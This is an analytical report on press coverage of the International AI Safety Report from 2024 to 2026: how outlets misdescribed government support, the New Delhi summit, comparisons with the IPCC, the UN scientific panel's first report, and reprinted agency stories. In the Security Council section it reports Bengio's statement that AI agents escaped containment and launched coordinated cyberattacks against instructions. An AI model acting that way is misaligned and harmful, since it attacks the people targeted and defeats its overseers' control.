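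The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold the Guardian's seven takeaways in *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*. The article's introduction mentions the report's origins, two Nobel laureates among the advisers and the coming summit in India, but not the missing American support.

Reporters who worked from the documents would have had trouble noticing the missing American support. The 2025 edition lists every panel member's name beside the nominating country, with the United States at the end. The 2026 edition lists the countries in one sentence and refers readers to a website for the names. That sentence introduces its list with "including", so a country's absence doesn't prove that it had no nominee. The online summary by Bengio and colleagues does give the figure of 29 nations, but it is dated 6 February, three days after the launch.

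The word "confirmed" suggests that Booth knew what to ask and put the question to Bengio. Bengio also spoke to other reporters before publication.

### Backed, signed and cosigned

No government signs the International AI Safety Report. The closest equivalent is writing a foreword, which a British and an Indian minister each did in 2026. The other governments nominated someone to the advisory panel, and the disclaimer describes them as having "supported its development".

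The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report uses a warmer verb, a form of "back", to describe the panel's position on the report. Some reporters may have taken the word from there. The meaning then changed from one text to the next.

| Text | Wording | Who is supposed to have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 2026 | "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" | The nominees |
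| Booth, TIME | "backed by 30 countries and international organizations" | Governments and international bodies |
| TIME's newsletter | "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations" | Governments and international bodies |
| Equitable Futures | "declined to sign the final version" | The American government |
| Taipei Times, 2025 | "signed by more than 150 experts" | The contributors |

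"Backed" is defensible if it means that a government helped by nominating an expert, but "cosigned" is not, because it implies that China, Britain and the EU endorsed the findings. The newsletter makes the same mistake when it calls the document an "intergovernmental report".

The Taipei Times (2025) had already used the verb "signed" for the first full report, in an article about the Paris summit that relayed criticism from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety. The article also gave the wrong number of experts, since that edition of the report had 96 contributors.

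Bengio may have used the word "sign" himself when he spoke to Booth, perhaps as shorthand for letting a country's name appear on the panel list, which would make TIME's mistake easy to forgive. But the word is misleading, because a government that refuses to sign a text is normally rejecting a commitment in it. The American government declined to be associated with a review of research that contained no commitment.

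The official count also hid the loss of American support. The 2026 edition counts countries and organisations together as "over 30", which is true of both 33 members with the United States and 32 without it. TIME also combined countries and organisations but gave the total as 30, two fewer than the 32 members.

Like BISI, a website that logs policy documents wrote of more than 30 countries, in AI Governance Tracker's *DSIT publishes International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone who compares that phrase with the 30 countries of 2025 will conclude that government support had grown, when it had shrunk by one large country. (The tracker wrote that the *experts* came from more than 30 countries, which could be right by accident. Besides the panel's 29 nations, the contributors include a professor from Sweden and a great many people based in the United States.)

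### The disagreement in TIME's story

Booth treated expert disagreement as a problem for policymakers who want to listen to scientists. He wrote that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun has called such concerns "complete B.S." He then reported that agreement was growing, and cited the "high degree of convergence" that the report's conclusion claims for its core findings.

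The convergence is mostly about the present. Near the start of his story, Booth quotes two findings, that evidence for several risks has "grown substantially" and that risk management is "improving but insufficient". His examples of firmer ground are also about what has already happened. AI systems match or beat experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, such as troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in cyber operations. LeCun could accept all of this and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

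The three men disagree about the future, and the report's contributors still differ on how fast AI will progress and how severe the risks are. The newsletter covered this better than the full story did, because it included the report's statement that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". It was less careful about biological weapons, describing an increasingly firm scientific consensus on risks such as AI helping novices, whereas the report's finding was that companies could not rule out such help.

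Bengio chairs the report and Hinton is a senior adviser, but LeCun is not among the writers, advisers or reviewers named in it. The contributors' agreement therefore doesn't show whether he has changed his view. But the writers did include Sayash Kapoor, who a year earlier had complained that speculation about existential risk was crowding out evidence. A finding that he and Hinton can both accept deserves some weight.

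Bengio told Booth that the debate had rested on opinion and theory when governments commissioned the first report in late 2023, and that a "much more mature discussion" was now beginning. This modest claim fits the report better than the idea that the scientists had settled their differences.

### A declaration without the words "safety" or "risk"

Governments had less than three weeks between the report's launch and the summit's main days. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in his foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report, and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that India, as host, had a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts. Bengio expected less from the summit, telling Transformer that he did not foresee treaties but that summits help countries coordinate informally.

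The summit declaration doesn't mention the report or the earlier summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and it doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk" (full text in Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Most of it is about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access to computing, shared examples of useful applications, retraining for workers and energy-efficient systems. In the paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They could have cited the report there, since it is a 220-page review of those aspects.

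The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text and also leaves out the report, so the omission was not a last-minute concession. Vaishnaw had lent his name to the report a week earlier, but by the end of the summit he was collecting signatures for a declaration that omitted it. On 20 February he had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80, as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported the next day.

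India published the declaration on 21 February with the names of 86 countries and two international organisations. More joined later, so articles about the declaration give different totals. The embassy's list has 87 countries, plus the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, and Brookings gives a higher total. The United States and China are both on the list.

### The report in New Delhi's news coverage

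AFP's story on the declaration, carried by Free Malaysia Today, covers the American signature, the critics, the investments and the refusal by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to hold hands on stage. It mentions the UN's new scientific panel on AI but not the International AI Safety Report. The Brussels Times, which drew on AFP, doesn't mention the report either.

Other outlets opened with different subjects. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) led with the number of signatories. "Back" is accurate in this case, because governments did endorse the declaration. The Fortune headline of Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also mentioned a "$200 billion boost". Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) began with the declaration's wording and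 the complaint that it was too generic.

AFP made the summit declaration sound more concerned with danger than it is. It wrote that the text "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of those three. The International AI Safety Report covers pathogens at length, so AFP could have cited it as a source for that concern. The Brussels Times went further and quoted the declaration as calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The declaration uses the word "secure", not "safe". That could be a translation error, but it attributes to the governments a promise about safety that they didn't make.

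Brookings published the fullest account of the report's place at the summit, on 12 March. It says Bengio presented the report in New Delhi, and argues that safety survived there as a practical matter of testing and standards. Its summary of the report resembles Vaishnaw's foreword more than the report's executive summary. Like the foreword, it covers model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, in that order, and then immature benchmarks and evidence gaps. Brookings discusses the American signature on the declaration at some length but doesn't mention that the United States had withheld its support for the report.

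Brookings compared the New Delhi summit to a trade show and put attendance at 300,000. In that setting, a scientific review more than two weeks old had little chance of becoming a story unless a government did something with it.

### Why Washington signed one document and not the other

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. AFP took the headline of its 20 February story, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), from his statement "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Indian news agency IANS also used the statement in *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The next day, the United States joined an international declaration about AI.

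The full speech makes the American position easier to understand than the headlines did. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that central control in the name of safety would make it easier to use AI for tyranny. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that fear had held it back for decades.

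Kratsios supported some rules, including an American framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and preferred regulation by sector. He proposed that other countries gain independence by buying American chips and models and running them under their own control. "Every country will want to chart their own AI destiny", he told NBC News in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. A country that relies on American suppliers is arguably not fully in charge of its AI, but Kratsios considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for anyone.

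Nothing in the declaration conflicts with this. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, promises to respect national sovereignty and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings concluded that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That explains why the United States signed the declaration, but not why it didn't support the report, which binds governments even less.

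The difference in subject between the two documents is a better explanation. The declaration is about adoption, which Kratsios had come to promote, and the report is about risks, many of which he would presumably call speculative. Relations with India, the host, probably mattered too, since the two countries signed a bilateral declaration during the summit that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". All of this is inference. Kratsios didn't mention the report in his speech, and different officials may have made the two decisions.

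Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American signature as evidence against the declaration. She told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that support from a country that had refused to sign in Paris showed the agenda had the industry's approval. Her argument is persuasive about the text's weakness but less so about who shaped it, since 85 other countries had signed by then, and many of them wanted affordable access to AI for reasons of their own.

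Stuart Russell was milder, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential", that the most important thing was to have any at all, and that countries should now build binding laws on them. The Brussels Times changed the quotation to "may not be entirely substantial", reported that he welcomed the declaration, and left out his call for binding laws. AFP described him as a computing expert and AI safety campaigner. He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which AFP didn't mention.

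## The comparison with the UN climate panel, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, Bengio and some news outlets have compared the International AI Safety Report to the work of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research. The comparison is awkward because governments sign off on at least the IPCC summaries that most people read, while no government signs the AI report. In July 2026 a new UN panel on AI, also led by Bengio, published its first report, and at least one writer then called that "an IPCC for AI".

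### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. It had 195 member governments when it finished its sixth round of assessments in 2023. These governments decide what the reports will cover and elect a bureau of scientists, which picks the authors from people nominated by governments and other organisations. Several hundred volunteer authors review published research for a full assessment.

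A full assessment by the UN climate panel has three large volumes, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it, plus a synthesis. An assessment usually takes five to seven years, but the sixth took nearly eight.

Outside experts and governments comment on the IPCC's drafts. Government delegates then go through each volume's summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, and approve it by consensus, a step that sets the IPCC apart. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates can get a sentence softened or cut, but afterwards their governments can't easily disown what is left. In August 2021, governments, including those of big oil exporters, approved a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

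The UN climate panel also uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. It rates its confidence in a finding at one of five levels, from very low to very high, depending on the quality and agreement of the evidence. When it can estimate a probability, it uses terms with set ranges: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%.

In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) discuss whether the IPCC should use AI to find and assess literature. They treat this as a political question as well as a technical one because, in their view, the IPCC does more than review research and write reports. Line-by-line approval, for example, adds nothing to the science but commits governments to a shared description of the problem.

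### The phrase before the report

The phrase "IPCC for AI" was in use before ChatGPT. Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, and Canada and France announced plans that December to model it on the IPCC. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* used the phrase for this plan. The article argued mainly from precedent, saying that the IPCC had given governments a common base of facts and that the policies built on it led to the Paris Agreement.

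The plan produced a rather different body. WBC-RTI's *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists 14 countries and the EU, but not China, as founding members, and gives the body's aim as bridging "the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Bengio was to co-chair its working group on responsible AI. Britain later asked him to lead another project that began as a copy of the IPCC.

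Ursula von der Leyen revived the idea in September 2023. According to Science|Business, a news site on research policy, she told the European Parliament that the IPCC provides policymakers with the latest science and that AI needed "a similar body". A few days earlier, after she made the same proposal at a G20 summit, Research Professional News ran the headline *Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants IPCC-like body to oversee artificial intelligence*. The IPCC has no oversight role, but von der Leyen had also called for a global framework for regulating AI, and the headline seems to have merged the two proposals.

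The best-known version of the idea was misunderstood in the same way. On 19 October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in the Financial Times and called it "an IPCC for AI" (Suleyman (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*). The panel would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a longer version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, which explicitly ruled out regulatory powers. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

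Suleyman and Schmidt proposed a panel that would only publish reviews, but PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* reported that they wanted one "to oversee AI". In *AI hysteria is out of control*, published on the British site Spiked, Lewis (2023) wrote that they wanted a panel to regulate AI. He feared that alarmism among experts could "strangle this technology at birth". That is a reasonable worry about a regulator, but it does not apply to the panel they proposed.

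The reporters had some excuse for confusing a scientific panel with a regulator, because one of the idea's supporters did not clearly separate the two. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). That wording left room for a regulator to come later. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* described the first body itself as one "for the regulation of AI".

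On 26 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain should "take inspiration from" the IPCC, which governments had set up to reach an international scientific consensus. He repeated the comparison at the summit when he announced Bengio's appointment. Computer Weekly and the Institute for Government, a British think tank, both reported the point about consensus. In *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Stickings (2023) wrote more modestly that the IPCC "pulls together scientific knowledge", a description that proved closer to what Britain commissioned.

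### Who compared the report with the IPCC

After Bletchley Park, the comparison came mostly from people involved in the report. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the report was "inspired by" the climate panel, and Mila said the same of the January 2025 edition. Bengio's post misnames the IPCC as the "International Panel on Climate Change". The correct word is "Intergovernmental", which describes the feature of the panel that the report didn't copy.

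News outlets used the comparison sparingly. AFP made it most clearly in its story on Bengio's talk in Paris in February 2025, which described the report as "designed to match" the IPCC's documents. Because this was agency copy, Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News and Malaysia's The Sun ran the same sentence. A few days later, in Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*, Lowey wrote that "the workings of" the IPCC had inspired the report, although the two differ most in how they work. Mila's launch statement, which he followed closely elsewhere, doesn't mention the workings.

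DeepLearning.AI's site had made the comparison in May 2024, so these examples all concern the first two editions. Transformer's launch interview in February 2026 did not make it. These articles are too few to show that the comparison was becoming less common, though by then the people who launched the report had less need to explain it by comparing it to something more familiar.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin took the comparison furthest. In its article on the interim report, the firm called the report an "apparent attempt to emulate" the IPCC, which it credited with setting a baseline of facts for climate talks (Gilbert + Tobin). The web address of its article on the 2025 edition contains the phrase "IPCC of AI". There, the firm wrote that the Bletchley Park summit had established a panel of 96 experts, and that this arrangement followed the model of the climate panel and the COPs,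 the yearly conferences where governments negotiate on climate.

This makes the report look more like the IPCC than it is. The 96 were all of the report's contributors, not just its panel. The comparison with the COPs has also become weaker, since the declarations from Paris and New Delhi didn't mention the report. But the firm's article on the interim report quoted Ciarán Seoighe's dissent, which the news stories on that edition had missed.

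### Point by point

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments in 2023 | None; about 30 countries and a few international bodies each nominate an adviser |
| Choice of writers | An elected bureau, from nominations | Bengio |
| Governments' say over the text | They approve each summary line by line | Their nominees comment on drafts, and Bengio decides |
| Disagreement | Delegates negotiate until they reach consensus | The writers describe it, and a panel member can record an objection |
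| Uncertainty | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Ordinary phrases such as "some experts" and "broad agreement" |
| Pace | Usually five to seven years for a full assessment | Three editions in 21 months, and two Key Updates |
| Policy | Assesses options but prescribes none | Reviews ways of reducing risk but makes no recommendations |
| Secretariat | Permanent, in Geneva | British, until the countries involved agree on a long-term home |

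The label "IPCC for AI" fits the second-to-last row best. Both bodies collect existing research for governments and leave the decisions to them, and someone who has never heard of the report quickly learns this from the label.

Most people know the IPCC as the body that established that climate change is real and that people cause it. Using its name for the AI report suggests that scientists have settled the main questions about AI and that governments have accepted the answers. The report claims neither. Its contributors still disagree about how severe the risks will become. The summary of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues says that the independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content, which an IPCC summary could not say. The interim edition's French summary, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*, makes the same point about the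 experts' discretion.

Some errors in the coverage look like ones a reader would make by taking the comparison literally. TIME's newsletter wrongly described the 2026 edition as "cosigned" by governments, a description that would be nearly right for an IPCC summary. There is no evidence, however, that the newsletter's writers had the IPCC in mind.

"Inspired by" is easier to defend than "IPCC for AI" because it leaves open how much the report copied. To make the differences clear, a reporter could add that governments advise on the AI report's text but don't approve it.

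The IPCC's fixed terms would have helped reporters, who had to choose between headlines about disagreement, uncertainty and danger. The two forecasts of a dramatic speed-up in the 2026 edition's pilot study were 20% and 8%, which would be "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The launch articles left out the figures, but they might well have included a word like "unlikely" if it had been in the executive summary.

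The IPCC can attach probabilities to warming partly because it has long temperature records and many climate models to compare. One pilot survey of forecasters is much weaker evidence, and the interim report's experts had no agreed method of estimating the probability of loss of control. A fixed scale would have usefully made the low confidence explicit, but it couldn't have supplied the missing probabilities.

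### Arguments over copying the IPCC

Suleyman and Schmidt argued that politicians lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed to know what they were regulating before they wrote laws. Politicians would learn from an impartial review which models exist, what those models can do and where the technology might be in three years. The panel would be cheap, and it would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role by staying out of research and policy.

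They presented this as the IPCC's way of working, but they wanted "computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats" to run the panel. At the IPCC, scientists write the reports and diplomats take part in the approval sessions. Their proposal kept the scientists and dropped the diplomats, and the longer version by Suleyman and colleagues lists independence from political interference among the proposal's attractions. Bengio's report is therefore closer to their "IPCC for AI" than to the IPCC.

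The AI report carries less political weight than the climate panel's reports because governments do not approve its summary. Climate panel delegates who have argued over every line of a summary have at least read it, and their governments have formally accepted it. Bengio cannot hold the governments that nominate his advisers to the AI report in the same way. It is unclear how much difference approval would have made at the Paris and New Delhi summits, since a government that dislikes a report can ignore it either way. But a government that had approved a summary on AI risk would find it harder to dismiss the contents as speculative a few weeks later.

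Requiring government approval, as the IPCC does, would slow the report, and the argument for speed is stronger on AI than on climate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found even a yearly report too slow, which is why they began publishing Key Updates in October 2025. If the report had followed the IPCC's timetable from the Bletchley Park summit, the first edition would have been due between late 2028 and late 2030. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% to 88% in a year, according to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), a summary of the UN panel's report. Delegates could also bring the rivalry between the United States and China into an approval session, where they would have strong incentives to fight over sentences on open models or chips.

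The IPCC is a less useful model for keeping a panel independent of companies. Climate scientists can use measurements from public satellites and weather stations, while much of the information about the most capable AI models belongs to the businesses that build them. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would encourage those businesses to share more. The longer proposal included a promise to protect their intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing. Suleyman, then at the start-up Inflection, and Amodei both ran companies that such a panel would assess. That doesn't make them wrong, but a panel that needs companies' goodwill to get information has to worry about losing that goodwill.

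Nearly three years later, existing safety tools still often depended on test data that the companies themselves released, according to the UN panel's report as summarised by Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

### The UN panel's report of July 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from all the UN's regions, who serve for three years and answer to no government or company. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

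The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is easy to confuse with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio is in charge of both, and both appeared just before a meeting of governments. Their names are also similar, since the older report began as the "International Scientific Report". They also share an argument. The *Preliminary Report* describes an evidence challenge for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had called nearly the same problem the "evidence dilemma".

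The UN report is broader, however. Its seven subject areas include health, education, human rights, culture and the environment, and it covers opportunities as well as risks. The International AI Safety Report had just narrowed its own scope in the 2026 edition.

The two also handle disagreement differently. Ressa told reporters that the UN panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Bengio's International AI Safety Report, the older project, has to record where experts disagree and why. If "IPCC for AI" is taken to mean a statement of what scientists agree on, it describes the UN panel better than it describes Bengio's report.

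#### A second "first"

On its website, the UN panel calls its report a "first-of-its-kind independent scientific assessment". The Associated Press had used "first-of-its-kind" in January 2025 for the International AI Safety Report, which was already in its second edition.

Most outlets accepted the claim. Reuters wrote that the UN report offered "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI", in a story that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard ran as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* said much the same of the report and also called the panel the first body of its kind. Infostart hedged slightly, calling the report "practically" the first independent global assessment.

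The word "first" is defensible if "global" means that the body belongs to the whole UN, whose 193 member states all received the report. Otherwise it is wrong, because experts from about 30 countries, led by the same man and with editorial independence, had been reviewing the same technology since 2024. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* accurately called the UN report the first scientific assessment of AI "commissioned by the United Nations".

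Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) was more restrained. The Chinese state news agency called the document simply "an independent scientific assessment" and took most of its article from the press release. It quoted in full Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But in its headline it described the report as one on governance, which is only part of one of the seven subject areas.

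Xinhua also left out that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, figures that Reuters, The National, dpa-AFX and The Indian Express all used. In February, Bengio had complained that the media paid too little attention to the concentration of power. In July, Ressa made it one of her three main points, and the press covered it, though more as a story about countries than about monopolies or politicians.

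Other headlines were about the difficulty of keeping up. Moon (2026) wrote *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* for the technology site Engadget, and Euronews also mentioned inequality in *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026).

#### Whether the label moved

Phillips, who works for the British patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk, applied the label to the new panel on 24 July, telling her readers to think of the report as "an IPCC for AI". She also called it the first "politically-neutral" global assessment, although the International AI Safety Report had been required to be neutral on policy since 2024. She meant the comparison partly as a warning, and asked whether governments would act on this report any more than on the IPCC's.

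The articles on the UN panel's report by Xinhua, Reuters, The National, dpa-AFX and Infostart mention neither the IPCC nor the International AI Safety Report. They introduce Bengio as the panel's co-chair. Readers who remembered him from February could easily have thought this was the same report, and other readers could not have learned from these articles that another one existed. Even Mila, which had launched the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, announced the UN report as the "First UN Scientific Panel Report on AI", a title that is correct but does little to distinguish the two.

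*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the two reports most clearly. It names both and describes what they have in common: concerns about jobs, biosecurity and personal autonomy, and gaps in how developers measure risk before release. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the two reports had helped different international forums converge on the same risks. The overlap may be a strength for a policymaker, since two differently chosen groups reached similar conclusions, but the groups were not fully independent because Bengio led both.

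Tanner and colleagues also report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the panel's work. But The National wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate more closely and to invest in technical expertise. The newspaper may have turned a finding about missing expertise into advice, as heise online had done with the 2026 edition. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did urge governments to act, but he was speaking for himself.

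A panel that is neutral on policy may still not be independent. The Brookings briefing lists a Tech Policy Press article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The press mostly used "independent" as part of the panel's name or in repeating the UN's description, and the news articles named above quote nobody who questioned the panel's independence.

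### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks against instructions. He then called for policies that neither of his reports is allowed to recommend (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He said governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require its developers to carry liability insurance. He also said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it.

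Bengio didn't name either report in the speech. An outlet that introduced him as chair of the International AI Safety Report would have been correct, but readers might then have taken his licensing proposal for one of the report's conclusions. "Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI" is even more likely to mislead in a story set at the UN, because it sounds as if the UN's own scientists had made the proposal. With either title, a reporter would need to add that he was giving his own opinion.

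## Reprinted articles and the three launches compared

At least two dozen web pages about the report come from five texts: stories by the Canadian Press, the Press Association, the Associated Press and AFP, and the press release of February 2026. Most of the pages copy their source word for word. When editors changed something, it was usually the headline.

### Two reporters on eleven pages

The Canadian Press story on the interim report appears on at least eight pages. Local sites in Barrie, Ontario, and Red Deer, Alberta, kept Karadeglija's byline and the agency's headline. CJME, a radio station in Saskatchewan, also credited her, and the broadcaster CTV listed the story under its original headline. iNFOnews, in British Columbia, kept the agency's credit but placed a profile of one of its own reporters and its own copyright notice, which forbids republication, below the story.

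Global News wrote a new headline, and its text lacks the closing line that credits the agency. An aggregator called WebJosh then copied Karadeglija's article twice, crediting one copy to CTV and the other to Global News, so it looks as if two national broadcasters independently found that the experts were divided.

The Independent's article on the same edition is also agency copy, though it ran under Landi's name alone. LBC, a British radio station, published Landi's text and headline signed "By Press Association", and the Jersey Evening Post ran the same text. All three versions have the slip in Michelle Donelan's quote. The agency, not the Independent, therefore probably decided to emphasise uncertainty among experts.

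### The Associated Press story and its typo

At the end of the Associated Press story of January 2025, Bengio says that people need to understand AI systems better "so that we can we can" make better decisions. Newsday, a New York newspaper, and Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives, both kept the repeated words, so they presumably copied the text unedited.

Two local American sites, WSLS in Virginia and AccessWDUN in Georgia, kept the agency's headline, *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025), including its ending about experts and the coming summit. ClickOnDetroit used the same headline for a photo gallery, which a crude search would count as an article.

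Idaho Business Review's copy, *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, doesn't have the typo. It has a shorter headline and a box of four "Key Highlights", which cover job loss and terrorism, the 30 countries that "back the report", AI running out of control, and the Paris summit. The box leaves out the disagreement among experts, which is still in the article's eighth paragraph. This copy also has the misapplied quote about biological weapons, as do Newsday's and Carrier Management's.

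Euronews did more work than the others. It quoted a sentence from the report that the agency had only paraphrased, so someone there had apparently opened the report. But it cut Bengio and the disagreement, and also the statement that the authors made no specific policy recommendations.

Something similar happened to AFP's story on Bengio's talk in Paris. Kenya's The Standard has it at two web addresses, one with AFP's name at the top and the other with only a date there.

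### Press releases and translated lists

Italy's Adnkronos news agency published the 2026 release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, labelled as promotional content for which PR Newswire has editorial responsibility. Australia's AAP has two pages for the release, the Office's 3 February version and the corrected one. AAP's disclaimer is at the bottom of the page.

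The Vietnamese business site VIR reprinted the press release without its standard closing paragraph. It credited PR Newswire (2026) at the end and did not label the text as promotional. In an added opening sentence, VIR wrote that the report identifies "evolving risks requiring governance attention". That sentence reads like a journalist's introduction and puts slightly more pressure on governments than the release does.

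The Guardian's 2026 list spread differently, through an Irish reprint and a Romanian retelling by Antena 3. Antena 3 credited the Guardian and kept all seven topics but shortened each one. The translation is less precise in places. The report describes reliable automation of long or complex tasks as something that "remains infeasible", while the Romanian text uses "imposibilă" (impossible), which sounds more permanent. The Guardian's 2025 list seems to have spread too, since *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, on the Greek site e-mc2.gr, has the same headline and format.

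Reprints repeat the original writer's choices about what to include. In 2024 this helped readers learn about disagreement, because Karadeglija mentioned it in her first sentence and every copy kept it there. The 2026 press release doesn't mention disagreement, so its copies don't either. None of the articles examined from the February 2026 launch is an agency reporter's own story on the findings, and the most reprinted text is the press release. If the wider coverage was similar, local readers in 2026 got the report's own selection of findings, whereas in 2024 they got a journalist's.

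### Why nobody knows how much coverage there was

The number of articles each launch produced is unknown. Web pages are easy to count, but eight pages with the same text contain one reporter's judgement. Counting pages to find out how journalists saw the interim report would give Karadeglija's view eight times the weight of Hemmadi's, although each wrote one article. The copies do matter for finding out what the public read, since people in Saskatchewan don't necessarily see the news from Barrie. But that would also require audience figures, because a listing on an aggregator can't count for as much as a page on Global News.

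The report's changing name makes things worse. A search for each edition's official title would miss the main agency stories of 2024 and 2025:

- The Canadian Press never gives the title. Karadeglija wrote of "a major international report".
- The Press Association called it the "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety", which was the name of the project rather than of the publication.
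- In January 2025, the Associated Press used the title of the interim edition, and so did Euronews.

The 2026 press release has the current title in its first sentence, as does every copy of it. Counting articles by title would therefore show coverage growing from edition to edition, but the growth could be mostly copies of press releases. Searching for Bengio's name would find the three agency stories but miss the Euronews article, which had cut his name.

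Getting a usable count would require searching for all the titles and for Bengio's name together with "report" and "AI", then grouping pages with nearly identical text and setting aside those from PR Newswire. The count would still miss translations such as Antena 3's unless the search covered those languages.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, show how much such cleaning can shrink a sample. From the news database GDELT, they collected the web addresses of 921,057 English-language articles about AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. To exclude aggregators and press release distributors, they kept only websites on an existing list of news outlets, which left 178,172 addresses. They could download only 31,252 of these articles, partly because of paywalls and dead links. Their filter works on whole websites,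 so it would remove PR Newswire's own site but not a press release on a newspaper's site. It would also count an agency story on five listed sites as five articles.

### The launches side by side

The table covers the articles described in the sections on each edition, with agency copies counted once.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
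|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Disagreement or uncertainty in three of the four main articles; pace of progress in Hemmadi's | Dangers in the Associated Press; DeepSeek in the Guardian; o3 in TechRepublic; uncertainty in Computer Weekly | Deepfakes and companions in the Guardian; companions in Politico; weak safeguards in heise online; uncertainty in Computer Weekly |
| Expert disagreement | In headlines, mostly without the reasons for it | Eighth paragraph of the Associated Press; missing from Euronews | Missing from the press release; TIME stressed growing agreement |
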